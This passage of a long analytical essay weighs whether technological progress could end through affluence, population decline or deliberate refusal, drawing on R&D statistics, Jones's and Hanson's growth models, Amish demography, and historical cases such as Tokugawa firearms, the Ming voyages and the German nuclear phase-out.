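The science writer John Horgan interviewed Stent for a book that revived the claim in the 1990s. In *The End of Science*, a lecture on the book at McGill University, Horgan (1997) argues that the greatest obstacle to pure science is its past success. He says scientists already have an essentially correct map of nature, from quarks to galaxies, so most of them can only fill in details. Ambitious scientists are left with speculation that no experiment can test, such as string theory. Horgan rejects the objection that physicists thought the same in 1900. He says they didn't, and that a few centuries of rapid discovery don't guarantee more.

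The next year, two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which seems to be more than a detail, and nobody yet knows why it happens. Since Stent's book, researchers in biology have learned to read whole genomes, rewrite genes and predict the shapes of proteins, though Stent could have called all of this application. The argument has the same problem as the lists of milestones, because whether it holds depends on what someone counts as deep.

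### Two replies from Caltech

Richard Dickerson, a physical chemist, complained that Stent considered chemistry and biology finished because their subject matter is finite, but physics finished because its subject matter is infinite. His main objection was that Stent had overlooked the one earlier change of comparable size, the invention of farming around 9000 BCE. Dickerson imagines a scholar of hunting at that time who is appalled to see people pen up animals and scatter seed. The scholar predicts that once nobody needs to hunt, the will to hunt will die and the young will waste their lives in idleness. Some early farmers may well have spent their spare time idly. But farmers who grew more than they ate could trade the surplus, which allowed others to become full-time artisans and led to cities and writing.

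This is a good counterexample to the claim that a release from want always leads to idleness. But Dickerson concedes that after the first burst of domestication, farm technology hardly changed for about ten thousand years, and that as late as 1700 most people lived in a way an early farmer would have recognized. He even suggests that the word "progress" may apply only to such bursts. So his history includes a very long plateau, though boredom did not cause it.

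He also rejected the idea that hardship produces the drive for progress. He argued that natural selection favored curiosity and intelligence because they help people survive, and that a few comfortable generations won't remove them. He presented this as something he preferred to believe, without evidence, but it is plausible that such old traits wouldn't vanish in decades. Still, people might satisfy their inherited curiosity with chess or video games as easily as with chemistry, which is close to what von Neumann feared.

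Delbrück was friendlier, calling the book bold and important and its case for an upper limit to progress persuasive. But he noticed that Stent treated Berkeley as representative of student unrest worldwide and assumed that affluence would spread across the globe quickly. Delbrück dismissed these points as details, but they matter more than that, because Berkeley was most of Stent's evidence that secure children lose their drive. *Kirkus Reviews* had reached a similar verdict when *The Coming of the Golden Age* came out, describing its argument as "provocative but not conclusive".

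Berkeley turned out to be a poor example of comfort ending the wish for progress. The San Francisco Bay Area, where the hippies were most visible, became the center of the personal computer industry within about ten years. Steve Jobs, who dropped out of college and traveled to India in search of enlightenment, co-founded Apple there in 1976.

### Research effort since 1969

If Stent was right, rich countries should by now be putting less into research. The United States has the longest good record. *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D, and ratio of R&D*, a table from the federal science statistics agency NCSES, begins in 1953, when R&D was 1.33 percent of GDP. The share had roughly doubled by 1964. It then fell to a little over 2 percent in the late 1970s, after the Moon landings, which fit Stent's view, but it later recovered. According to ITIF's *Federal Government's R&D Intensity Fallen by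 50 Percent Since 1964* (2026), the share grew by 22 percent between 1964 and 2024, and inflation-adjusted R&D spending has increased almost eighteenfold since 1955.

Most of this money goes into developing products. Stent and the younger Spengler were thinking more of basic research, which people do for the sake of knowledge with no particular use in view. NCSES's *U.S. R&D-to-GDP Ratio Reached 3.43% in 2022, Driven by Experimental Development* gives its share of the total, from which one can work out how much of the economy it takes:

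| Year | All R&D, % of GDP | Basic research, % of R&D | Basic research, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 2.8 | 12.5 | 0.35 |
| 2010 | 2.7 | 18.8 | 0.51 |
| 2022 | 3.4 | 14.6 | 0.50 |

The country is much richer than it was five years before Stent's book, and it now spends a larger share of its income on basic research. That share has been flat since 2010, which is still far from the end of progress that Stent expected within decades.

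The source of the money has changed, though. Federal R&D spending has fallen by half relative to the economy since 1964, and business has more than made up for it. Companies pay for research because they expect to sell the results, so their spending is indirect evidence that comfortable customers still want new things. The OECD reports that public R&D budgets fell by more than 5 percent in real terms in 2025 in the nine countries with figures, and by 7.9 percent in the United States. In the same estimates, defense research grew strongly in Europe and Japan, which does not suggest that people feel too secure.

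Research spending doesn't show how much people want progress, since a bored researcher is paid as much as a keen one. Bloom and his colleagues, whose figures on computer chips show how much harder each improvement has become, estimate that total American research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s, while its productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41. Most of that fall is much more likely to come from harder problems than from the weariness a follower of Stent might blame, because weariness alone would have to cut a researcher's output to about a fortieth of what it was in the 1930s. But these figures can't rule out a moderate loss of enthusiasm as well.

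These figures count against the last step of Stent's argument, in which progress slows because people stop trying. They provide almost no evidence about the earlier steps, because nobody has long-run data on the will to power.

### What secure people say they want

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart came closest to testing the earlier steps. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he proposed that people give priority to whatever was scarce when they were young, and that those who grow up safe and well fed care less about order and prices and more about freedom and having a say. This closely resembles Stent's account of how security changes the next generation, but Inglehart tied the change to conditions in youth, and his explanation didn't require parents to pass on a drive.

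His surveys asked people to choose among national goals. In six West European countries around 1970, the people he called materialists, who put economic and physical security first, outnumbered postmaterialists, who put self-expression first, by about four to one. The ratio was more than ten to one among the oldest people, but the groups were roughly equal among those born after the war. The younger people mostly kept their values as they aged, and by the 2000s the two groups were about the same size overall. So Stent was probably right that affluence has a lasting effect on what the next generation values.

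The surveys don't show that the change reduces the wish to discover or invent. Postmaterialists tend to be better educated, and somebody who cares about self-expression may find research more attractive than a materialist does. But Inglehart found that faith in science and technology is relatively high in societies that put survival first, which are mostly poorer, so enthusiasm for technology does seem to decline as countries get rich. Rich countries have nevertheless kept funding a great deal of research, so the decline evidently hasn't been enough to stop it.

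Trust in science also has not declined steadily as wealth has grown. In the General Social Survey, about four in ten Americans have expressed a great deal of confidence in the scientific community in most rounds since 1973, while income per person has roughly doubled. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023, and was 76 percent a year later. A change that quick has more to do with the pandemic and party politics than with comfort.

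Belief in progress has weakened in a way that doesn't fit Stent's argument either. In a 2022 Pew survey of 19 mostly rich countries, a median of 70 percent expected today's children to be worse off financially than their parents. Stent's Golden Age requires people who want nothing more because they have enough. People who fear that their children will be poorer are insecure, and the first step of his argument implies that insecure parents raise Faustian children.

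That first step, from security to a weaker drive, looks doubtful in any case. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by Alex Bell and colleagues, linked patents to tax records and found that children of the richest 1 percent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Much of the gap reflects schooling and contact with inventors, so it doesn't prove that comfort strengthens the drive. But if security weakened the drive as much as Stent thought, we would expect the children of the rich to be among the least likely to become inventors.

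### How few people progress needs

Progress may continue even if the average person becomes less interested in science. In most of the countries with full data, fewer than one worker in fifty works in R&D, and the OECD counts only about two thirds of these workers as researchers. The rest of the population need not be interested in science, as long as they buy the products or pay the taxes that fund this work.

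There is a catch, which is that the keenest people can disappear faster than the average falls. Suppose that interest in research follows a bell curve. The table shows what happens to the groups that were once the keenest tenth and the keenest hundredth if everyone's interest drops by the same amount, measured in standard deviations. (About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.)

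| Fall in average interest | Share as keen as the former top 10% | Share as keen as the former top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 6.3% | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.04% |

A fall of half a standard deviation might be hard to notice in daily life, but it would remove three quarters of the people in the last column. Since the world has nearly six billion adults, about 14 million would remain, more than the roughly nine million full-time researchers that UNESCO counted in 2018. After a fall of one standard deviation, only about 2.5 million would remain, and laboratories would have to rely on people who were less keen. Laboratories surely do so already, since not everyone with the interest has the talent or schooling, and many people take the job for the salary.

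Comfort could also make most people more indifferent to progress without affecting those who do research because they enjoy it. Countries also become comfortable at different times. China now has more researchers than any other country, and most people there were poor a generation or two ago, so even if Stent's mechanism works as he described, it should have barely started there.

Stent himself expected a Faustian minority to survive. He assumed that it would only keep the existing machinery running, but he gave no good reason why people with that temperament would be content with maintenance. Dickerson's history suggests that they wouldn't be, since a small minority created cities, writing and metalworking while nearly everybody else went on farming, though this took thousands of years. A minority can keep progress going without the majority's interest, but the speed of progress depends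 on the minority's size and how much the others are willing to spend on it.

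## Whether falling populations end progress

The size of that minority also depends on how many people there are. If each generation is smaller than the last, the number of potential researchers falls, and progress could fade even if people stay as curious as ever and nobody opposes it.

### The projections

In its current projection, published in July 2024, the United Nations expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion in 2100, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, compared with about 30 percent a decade earlier.

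The reason is falling fertility. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries are below that. According to UN figures reported by the news site Scoop, nearly a fifth of countries, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, have fewer than 1.4 births per woman. The world's population is still growing because so many people are young enough to have children.

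Populations had already peaked by 2026 in 64 countries and territories, almost all of them in Europe and East Asia, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population*. Those regions do a large share of the world's research, so their decline matters more for progress than the world total does. The UN expects the countries already past their peak in 2024 to lose 14 percent of their people over thirty years, or about 0.5 percent a year. China's population would shrink twice as fast, from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

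World population may peak sooner, at about 9 billion around 2056, according to an analysis by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick described in IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They think world fertility is already near the replacement level, which the UN doesn't expect for another two decades.

### Charles Jones's empty planet

The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, asked what standard theories of growth imply if such a decline never ends. In these theories, growth comes from people discovering ideas. In Jones's version, income per person rises in step with the stock of knowledge, A, which grows at a rate proportional to

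N × A^(−β)

where N is the population and β measures how much harder it gets to find ideas as knowledge accumulates. The population shrinks at a constant rate η. Growth then slows toward zero, and knowledge approaches a ceiling of

A₀ × (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

where A₀ is today's knowledge and g is its present growth rate. Jones takes β to be about 3, from the work of Bloom and his colleagues. If knowledge now grows by 1 percent a year and the population shrinks by 1 percent, the ceiling is A₀ × 4^(1/3), or 59 percent above today's level. Half of that gain comes in the first 49 years. (Jones prints half-lives of 85 to 133 years, but those fit a decline of 0.5 percent a year.) He calls the result the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. Living standards stagnate while the population slowly vanishes.

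Counting research in years of today's effort gives the same answer. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year forever does as much research in total as today's population would do in a hundred years. In the model, everything discovered so far took the equivalent of about 33 years of today's effort, so the total can rise at most fourfold, from 33 to 133. With β = 3, doubling knowledge takes eight times as much research (an r of one third), so a fourfold increase in research raises knowledge by only 59 percent.

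The next table shows how many times today's level knowledge can reach if it starts out growing by 1 percent a year.

| Population decline per year | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.25% | 55 | 5.0 | 2.4 |

If ideas never get harder to find (β = 0), a slow population decline still allows enormous progress. With β = 3, even a very slow decline allows little more than a doubling. The amount of progress therefore depends at least as much on how quickly ideas get harder to find as on the birth rate.

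Knowledge also grows slowly if the population merely stops growing. With β = 3, it would be 91 percent higher after two centuries, compared with 53 percent if the population shrank by 1 percent a year. If the old growth of 1 percent had continued, knowledge would be more than seven times its starting level. With a constant population, knowledge has no upper limit, but it would take almost 900 years to triple. In *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones explains that long-run growth in living standards depends on growth in the number of people looking for ideas. For the first two hundred years, then, most of the slowdown in his model comes from the end of population growth rather than from the decline itself.

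Some of the other assumptions make the result too bleak. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so halving their number may reduce discoveries by less than half. When Jones allows for this and sets β to 2 to match, the final gain is about 90 percent. He also treats researchers as a fixed share of the population, which is probably the weakest assumption, since that share has room to grow. Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development thinks that less discrimination and a greater focus on innovation could prolong rapid progress, though he expects growth to slow eventually. If the share of people doing research rose tenfold tomorrow, Jones's ceiling would rise from 1.6 to 3.1 times today's knowledge.

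Jones doubts that better education can make up for a falling population, because giving every generation sixteen years of school can't keep making each one more capable than the last. He assumes that knowledge is never lost. If it were, living standards would fall instead of leveling off.

A government could try to raise the birth rate. In the model, parents have children because they love them and ignore the chance that a child will discover something useful to everyone. A planner who counts those discoveries would want larger families. But each new idea adds less when there is already a great deal of knowledge per person. If the planner waits too long, the discoveries no longer justify what it takes to raise the extra children, and even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. In Jones's example, where the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, that point comes when growth falls to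 about 0.1 percent. If growth starts at 1 percent, the government would have about 240 years to act.

Jones says none of this is a forecast. He mentions several ways it could fail, including high-fertility groups coming to dominate the population.

### Hanson's heirs

Robin Hanson, whose model of successive growth modes came up earlier, predicts in his Overcoming Bias blog post *Bow To Our Future Overlords* that world population will fall and that the economy and innovation will shrink with it. He expects "Amish-like insular fertile cultures" to eventually replace the societies that are dying out. He compares these cultures to the early Christians, who in his account outbred the rest of the Roman Empire.

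He doesn't expect governments to prevent the decline. He writes that a large enough subsidy per child would work, but only voters who want more children will elect politicians willing to pay for it. He adds that past societies consistently failed when they tried to reverse falling fertility. Rachael Ngai, an economist at the London School of Economics, was also doubtful in GovAI's 2020 webinar *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*. She pointed out that women do about three hours of housework and childcare for every hour that men do, and thought childcare subsidies and maternity leave wouldn't be enough.

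Hanson adds an emphasis on insularity. Plenty of religious groups have large families, but their children watch the same films and go to the same universities as everyone else, and within a few generations the groups have small families too. Even national cultures, which were once quite resistant to outside influence, converged. To keep its birth rate, a group must keep its young people from absorbing the surrounding culture, and limiting technology is one way to do that. Limiting technology normally makes a group poorer than its neighbors, but Hanson argues in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* that this disadvantage becomes small once innovation has stopped, because there is little new technology to miss.

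### How the Amish choose technology

The Amish, a Christian group with roots among the Swiss Anabaptists, live mostly in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana. Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, has its own mostly unwritten rules, the Ordnung, which allow some technologies and forbid others. Members review these rules twice a year, before communion, and try to reach near-unanimous agreement. A few people often start using a new device before there is a rule about it. The bishop and ministers watch what happens, and the district then accepts the device, forbids it or compromises. They mainly want to know whether it will draw people away from home or make neighbors need each other less.

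Most Amish may ride in a car but not own one. Many share a telephone in a shed by the road but won't have one in the kitchen. They refuse electricity from the public grid, but many of their workshops run power tools on compressed air from a diesel engine. Hanson, who isn't a specialist on the Amish, describes the general principle behind these compromises in much the same way. He says such groups avoid technologies that bring a lot of contact with outsiders, either through everyday use or through the training needed to maintain them.

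The Amish are an imperfect example of turning away from progress. They judge each invention by its effect on the community, and might easily accept a drug or a crop that didn't affect family or church life. But almost nobody in these communities does research, since Amish children normally leave school after the eighth grade. A world of such communities would probably use many existing technologies but invent very few.

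### Two hundred years of doubling

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts the Amish population of North America at 421,200 in June 2026 and says it doubles about every 20 years. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults.

The doubling time is less certain than the others. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, complained that people often cite a doubling time without showing where it comes from. The college's population estimates since 2017 imply a doubling every 22 years, and its figures for the latest year alone imply 28. But the number of church districts rose 5.5 percent in that same year, which implies 13 years, so a single year's figures are too noisy to rely on. Over a longer period, the districts increased from 200 in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025, according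 to the college's *Population Growth* page, a doubling every 19 years. *How Do I Count Thee* also used settlements, households and ordained men, and most of its results were within a few years of 20.

Small differences in the doubling time have large effects over two centuries. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that everyone else declines by 1 percent a year from a peak of 10.3 billion in 2085.

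| Doubling time | Amish in 100 years | In 200 years | In 300 years | Amish outnumber everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 13 million | 431 million | 14 billion | about 2265 |
| 22 years | 10 million | 230 million | 5 billion | about 2285 |
| 28 years | 5 million | 60 million | 0.7 billion | about 2335 |

Even in the fastest row, the Amish remain a negligible share of the world's population for the rest of this century. Adding the Haredim, the strictly Orthodox Jews whom Hanson also has in mind, doesn't change this much. A reader of Overcoming Bias calculated that the two groups together have fewer than 3 million members and would reach about 100 million in a century, or 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's population.

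### Whether the growth can last

In an earlier post, *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson wrote that groups like the Amish lose so many young people that it wasn't obvious they could keep growing. Present figures suggest that they could lose many more and still grow. If couples have five children and all who stay in the church marry and have children, the community stops growing only when three of the five leave. Retention has also risen over the past hundred years, according to Steven Nolt, a historian at Elizabethtown College cited in The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*. Communities that keep more of their children also grow faster, so average retention may well continue to rise.

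High Amish fertility could be harder to maintain. The Jabberwocking blog post *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* dismisses it as the result of keeping women at home with little education. If that is the main cause, Amish population growth over the next two centuries depends on whether young women continue to accept those limits.

Land is a more immediate problem. A reader of Hanson's post argued that isolated rural communities can't grow to hundreds of millions, because they will either run out of space and have fewer children or move to cities, where they will meet the culture they were avoiding. If every household of seven had a 50-acre farm, 431 million Amish would need about 3 billion acres, which is more than the entire United States. Many Amish have already left farming for workshops, construction and factories. *A Demographic Profile of the Elkhart-LaGrange Old Order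 Amish Settlement* (Meyers 2022) traces this shift in the third-largest settlement. The shift may already be reducing births a little. The American Spectator cites a study that found modest signs of family planning among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers in general, but none among those who live on farms without phones.

City life is evidently compatible with very large families if the community is closed enough. Most Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, live in crowded cities, yet Jones cites a study from 2000 which found that ultra-Orthodox women in Israel had more than seven children on average.

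The Amish also depend on the economy around them. They buy steel, engines and medicines from outsiders and sell them furniture and food. Because they are pacifists, they also rely on other people's armies. A society that was mostly Amish would have to provide all this itself or go without. Another Overcoming Bias reader doubted that the Amish would stay the same while filling these roles. Hanson concedes that they would have trouble running a whole economy and defending themselves, and that some groups would assimilate, as he thinks the Mormons are doing. But he considers them better placed than any competitor he can identify. He suggests that economists and engineers start simplifying what they know, so that small communities with different values can use it later.

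These projections assume a constant growth rate for centuries, and von Foerster's population equation failed in much less time. Hanson's argument is stronger than the table in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the Amish in particular. If their birth rate falls, any other group that stays fertile and insular will take their place, and one such group is enough. This makes an eventual recovery in world population fairly plausible. It is much less certain that the group's descendants would still limit technology, because once they made up the whole world's population, they would have no outsiders left to avoid.

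### Whether AI comes first

Jones and Hanson both think AI could keep falling populations from ending progress. At the webinar, Jones asked, "does the AI revolution come soon enough to avoid the empty planet?"

Hanson tried to calculate the deadline in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*. He assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which grows for another thirty years and then shrinks forever. If it doubles every D years on the way up and halves every H years on the way down, its entire output during the decline equals what it would have produced in another

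D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years of growth. With D = 24 and H = 60, which corresponds to a fertility of about 1.5, the answer is 43 years, or 73 with the thirty years before the peak. A halving time of 30 years gives 58 in total, and one of 120 years gives 92. Hanson therefore expects roughly sixty to ninety more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. He thinks it will be hard to reach human-level AI within that limit, and harder still if governments slow AI down on purpose.

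Jones's model gives almost exactly the same ceiling, about 43 years' worth of steady growth, if β = 3 and the population halves every 60 years. But the two estimates aren't independent, because both assume that steady growth requires research effort to rise by about 3 percent a year. Hanson's claim that innovation will "grind to a halt" is too strong even on his own assumptions. As a reader of his blog pointed out, a smaller economy innovates less but doesn't stop innovating. Sixty years after the peak, the rate of innovation would still be half its peak level.

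Most of the median dates for general AI discussed earlier fall before the population starts to decline, even if it peaks in 2056. Only the survey date for automating every occupation comes later.

AI could make up the shortfall in research effort without matching people at everything. With β = 3, keeping growth at 1 percent takes 3 percent more research effort every year. If the population falls by 1 percent a year, the remaining researchers have to become about 4 percent more productive each year, doubling their productivity every 17 or 18 years. If every scientist in the world had the gain that technical workers reported in METR's survey, that would cover 8 to 17 years of the required growth. But AI would have to keep delivering such gains for as long as the population declined.

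Jones is cautious about how fast this can happen, because AI may speed up only some of the work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model three futures with different degrees of automation, and in each, explosive growth takes decades to arrive. If machines take over every task, income becomes infinite in about two centuries. This is slow for a singularity, but population decline is slow too. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year takes about seventy years to halve. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who spoke at the same webinar, expected AI to take over research one task at a time, with each step making the remaining people more productive. He thought that might be enough to escape the Empty Planet even without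 a singularity.

Ngai was more skeptical in 2020, partly because video-recognition systems then identified people drinking coffee in less than 10 percent of cases. That evidence is long out of date, and AI has several decades to improve before the world's population starts to fall. Population decline therefore threatens progress mainly if AI stalls for most of a century, as in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams. Each generation would then have fewer people than the last to restart AI progress.

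## When societies have refused a technology

People could also decide to stop technological progress, even if they remain numerous and curious. Vinge thought competition would defeat any such decision, but he examined no cases of societies refusing a technology. The table summarizes six well-known cases.

| Case | What people gave up | Who decided | What it cost them | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
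| Firearms in Japan | Improving guns, and most military use of them | The Tokugawa shoguns | Little until 1853, then military weakness | About 200 years |
| Ming ocean voyages | State fleets to the Indian Ocean | The emperor and his officials | Little for 80 years, later perhaps influence at sea | Over 500 years for state fleets, much less for private trade |
| Luddites, 1811–12 | Nothing, though they tried to stop some textile machines | Workers, against employers and the government | Executions and lost livelihoods | Under two years, in a few districts |
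| Nuclear power | New reactors, and in some countries all reactors | Voters, governments and regulators | In Germany, €3–8 billion a year | Decades, with several recent reversals |
| Supersonic airliners | In the US, a national airliner and supersonic flight over land | Congress, regulators and airlines | A few hours on each long flight | Since 1971, with a reversal under way |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Births from cloned or edited embryos | Scientists and legislatures | Little so far | Since the late 1990s, with one known breach |

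### Guns and ocean fleets

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, describes how the country then went back to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power around 1600, brought the gunsmiths under central control, required a license for each order, and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thought the samurai, the warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman from a distance. He took the story as proof that a society can give up a technology if it wants to.

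Historians of Japan have corrected much of this. The shogun and the regional lords kept arsenals and schools of gunnery. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell shows that farmers also owned a great many guns, which they used against boar and deer. After a rebellion in 1637–38, Japan had hardly any fighting for two centuries, so nobody had much reason to improve guns. The usual weapon in 1850 was still a matchlock of a kind that European armies had abandoned around 1700. After American warships arrived in 1853, the lords rushed to buy modern weapons, and by 1868 an army with imported rifles had overthrown the shogunate.

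Gunpowder is a standard example for people who think that technology drives history. *Guns and Government* (2017), a comparison of Europe and Japan, suggests that this view is popular partly because it is simpler than the alternatives. Japan supports the critics of this view, because guns barely changed there for two hundred years while they kept changing in Europe. But it isn't a good example of a society that renounced a weapon while its enemies kept it, because it rearmed as soon as it had such enemies.

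Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming emperors sent seven fleets under the admiral Zheng He into the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. The first reportedly carried about 27,000 men. The court then ended the voyages. Many officials saw them as expensive displays, since they brought back tribute and goodwill but little revenue. The Mongols on the northern border were a more pressing danger.

After the state voyages ended, Chinese merchants kept trading by sea with Southeast Asia, illegally until 1567, when the court relaxed a ban on private trade that was older than the voyages. Ending the voyages did China little harm for a long time because no rival took the fleets' place. The Portuguese reached southern China only in the 1510s, and Ming ships drove them off in 1521 and 1522. The harm after that is hard to determine, because voyages that earned so little might never have led to a trading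 empire even if they had continued. The Chinese navy didn't operate in the Indian Ocean again until 2008, when it went to protect merchant ships from Somali pirates.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines at night, mostly in 1811 and 1812. They destroyed about a thousand knitting frames in and around Nottinghamshire. The frame had been invented more than two hundred years earlier, and the knitters objected to employers who used it to make shoddy stockings with cheap, untrained labor. The Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth by hand, opposed technology more directly, because they attacked machines that did their own job.

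Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. The machines spread anyway. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) cites figures of about 100 mechanical shears in Yorkshire in 1806 and 1,462 in 1817. By then more than a third of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work.

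This attempt at refusal failed because the people who wanted to refuse didn't own the machines or have a vote in Parliament, while the owners and voters expected to profit. Any group today that objects to a technology but has no power over those who build it would fail for the same reason.

### Reactors and supersonic airliners

Nuclear power is probably the most valuable technology that rich democracies have partly given up. American utilities later canceled every reactor they ordered from 1974 through 1979. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. That probably overstates the effect of regulation, because high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry in the 1970s.

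AI Impacts argues more generally that limiting the use of a technology also slows its development. The cost of a product usually falls by a fixed share each time its total output doubles. If that share is 20 percent, an industry that doubles its output four times cuts its costs by 59 percent. An industry whose opponents stop it after one doubling cuts its costs by only 20 percent, so its product costs almost twice as much. Investors may then avoid the technology because of its price long after the protests have ended.

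In Germany, opposition to nuclear power grew into a national movement after February 1975, when farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear energy. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010, but reversed the decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. The last three German reactors closed in April 2023.

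The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimate that Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima cost the country between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of this cost comes from deaths due to air pollution, because coal plants and imported electricity replaced much of the lost nuclear power. The total was about 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the country's output, which a rich society can afford indefinitely. Germany could also buy power from neighbors that kept their reactors, much as the Amish depend on outsiders who make steel and engines.

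Several other countries have turned back towards nuclear power. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase it out, but parliament allowed replacement reactors again in 2010. Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. In the same year, the Italian government approved a draft law to bring back nuclear power, which the country had given up after a referendum in 1987. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and has since restarted more than a dozen. Expensive gas, climate targets and growing demand for electricity contributed to these reversals. Other countries never stopped using nuclear power, and in 2024 the world's reactors produced more electricity than ever.

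Supersonic flight is a weaker example of refusal because the airplanes also lost money. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, after a campaign against its noise, pollution and cost. In 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom. Britain and France carried on with Concorde, which crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours but burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, between 1976 and 2003. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for about seven months.

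The U.S. ban on civilian supersonic flight over land closed the busiest overland routes, which weakened the business case for supersonic airliners and left manufacturers with little reason to develop a quieter one. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban. If someone then builds a profitable supersonic airliner, the ban will look more important than it does now. So far, the countries that were free to continue have also given up, which suggests that the market would have ended supersonic travel even without opposition.

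### Cloned and edited children

Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal, was the only success in 277 attempts. After her creators announced her birth in 1997, dozens of countries banned human cloning. Scientists in Shanghai reported cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical obstacles are probably smaller now, but there is still no confirmed human clone.

Many countries prohibit heritable gene editing, which alters an embryo in a way that the child can pass on, and there has been one known breach. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though five of the 75 allowed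 exceptions.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) finds this case notable because countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though she thinks it would make them more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to hold back. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a refusal by everyone who could continue. But the temptation is weaker than it sounds, because a country that edited its embryos would wait more than twenty years for the first of them to start work and would have to experiment to learn which changes helped. Couples with an inherited disease can also usually have their embryos screened instead. Pressure to abandon the refusal may soon grow, since Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million for research on heritable editing.

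### Why competition should defeat refusal

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives the general argument against lasting refusal in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) and calls it "military–economic adaptationism". Societies adopt different technologies and institutions, and those whose combination brings more wealth or military power conquer the others, outgrow them, or frighten them into copying. This can happen even if nobody wants the result, since a society may adopt a weapon it hates because a neighbor has it.

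Dafoe doesn't conclude that people have no choice. He argues that much of the earlier disagreement among scholars came from looking at different scales. A historian who studies one factory over ten years sees managers and workers deciding how to use a machine, while one who compares continents over five centuries sees the same useful inventions spread nearly everywhere. Both can be right. On this view, Japan's two centuries with the matchlock are a local variation, which ended when the country came within reach of stronger states.

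How long such a variation can last depends on how much the refusal slows economic growth. Suppose two societies start out equally rich, and refusing a technology lowers one society's annual growth rate by d. The other society will be k times as rich as the one that refused after ln(k)/d years.

| Growth lost per year | Rival twice as rich after | Rival ten times as rich after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 690 years | 2,300 years |
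| 1 point | 70 years | 230 years |
| 5 points | 14 years | 46 years |
| 10 points | 7 years | 23 years |

Giving up reactors makes Germany's electricity somewhat more expensive each year but doesn't lower the growth rate of its whole economy. The loss therefore doesn't compound, and Germany doesn't belong even in the table's first row. A society that refused a technology that speeds up research, however, would fall further behind every year. If machines brought anything like the explosive growth that Davidson and Roodman consider possible, a country that refused them would be in the bottom rows, where it would fall far behind in years rather than centuries.

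The pressure to adopt new technology also varies over time. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that governments promote new technology partly because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. They find that countries adopt technologies faster when power is spread among several rivals than when a few states hold most of it. The two oldest cases fit this finding fairly well. Ming China was by far the strongest state in its region, and Tokugawa Japan was surrounded by sea and had no neighbor that wanted to invade.

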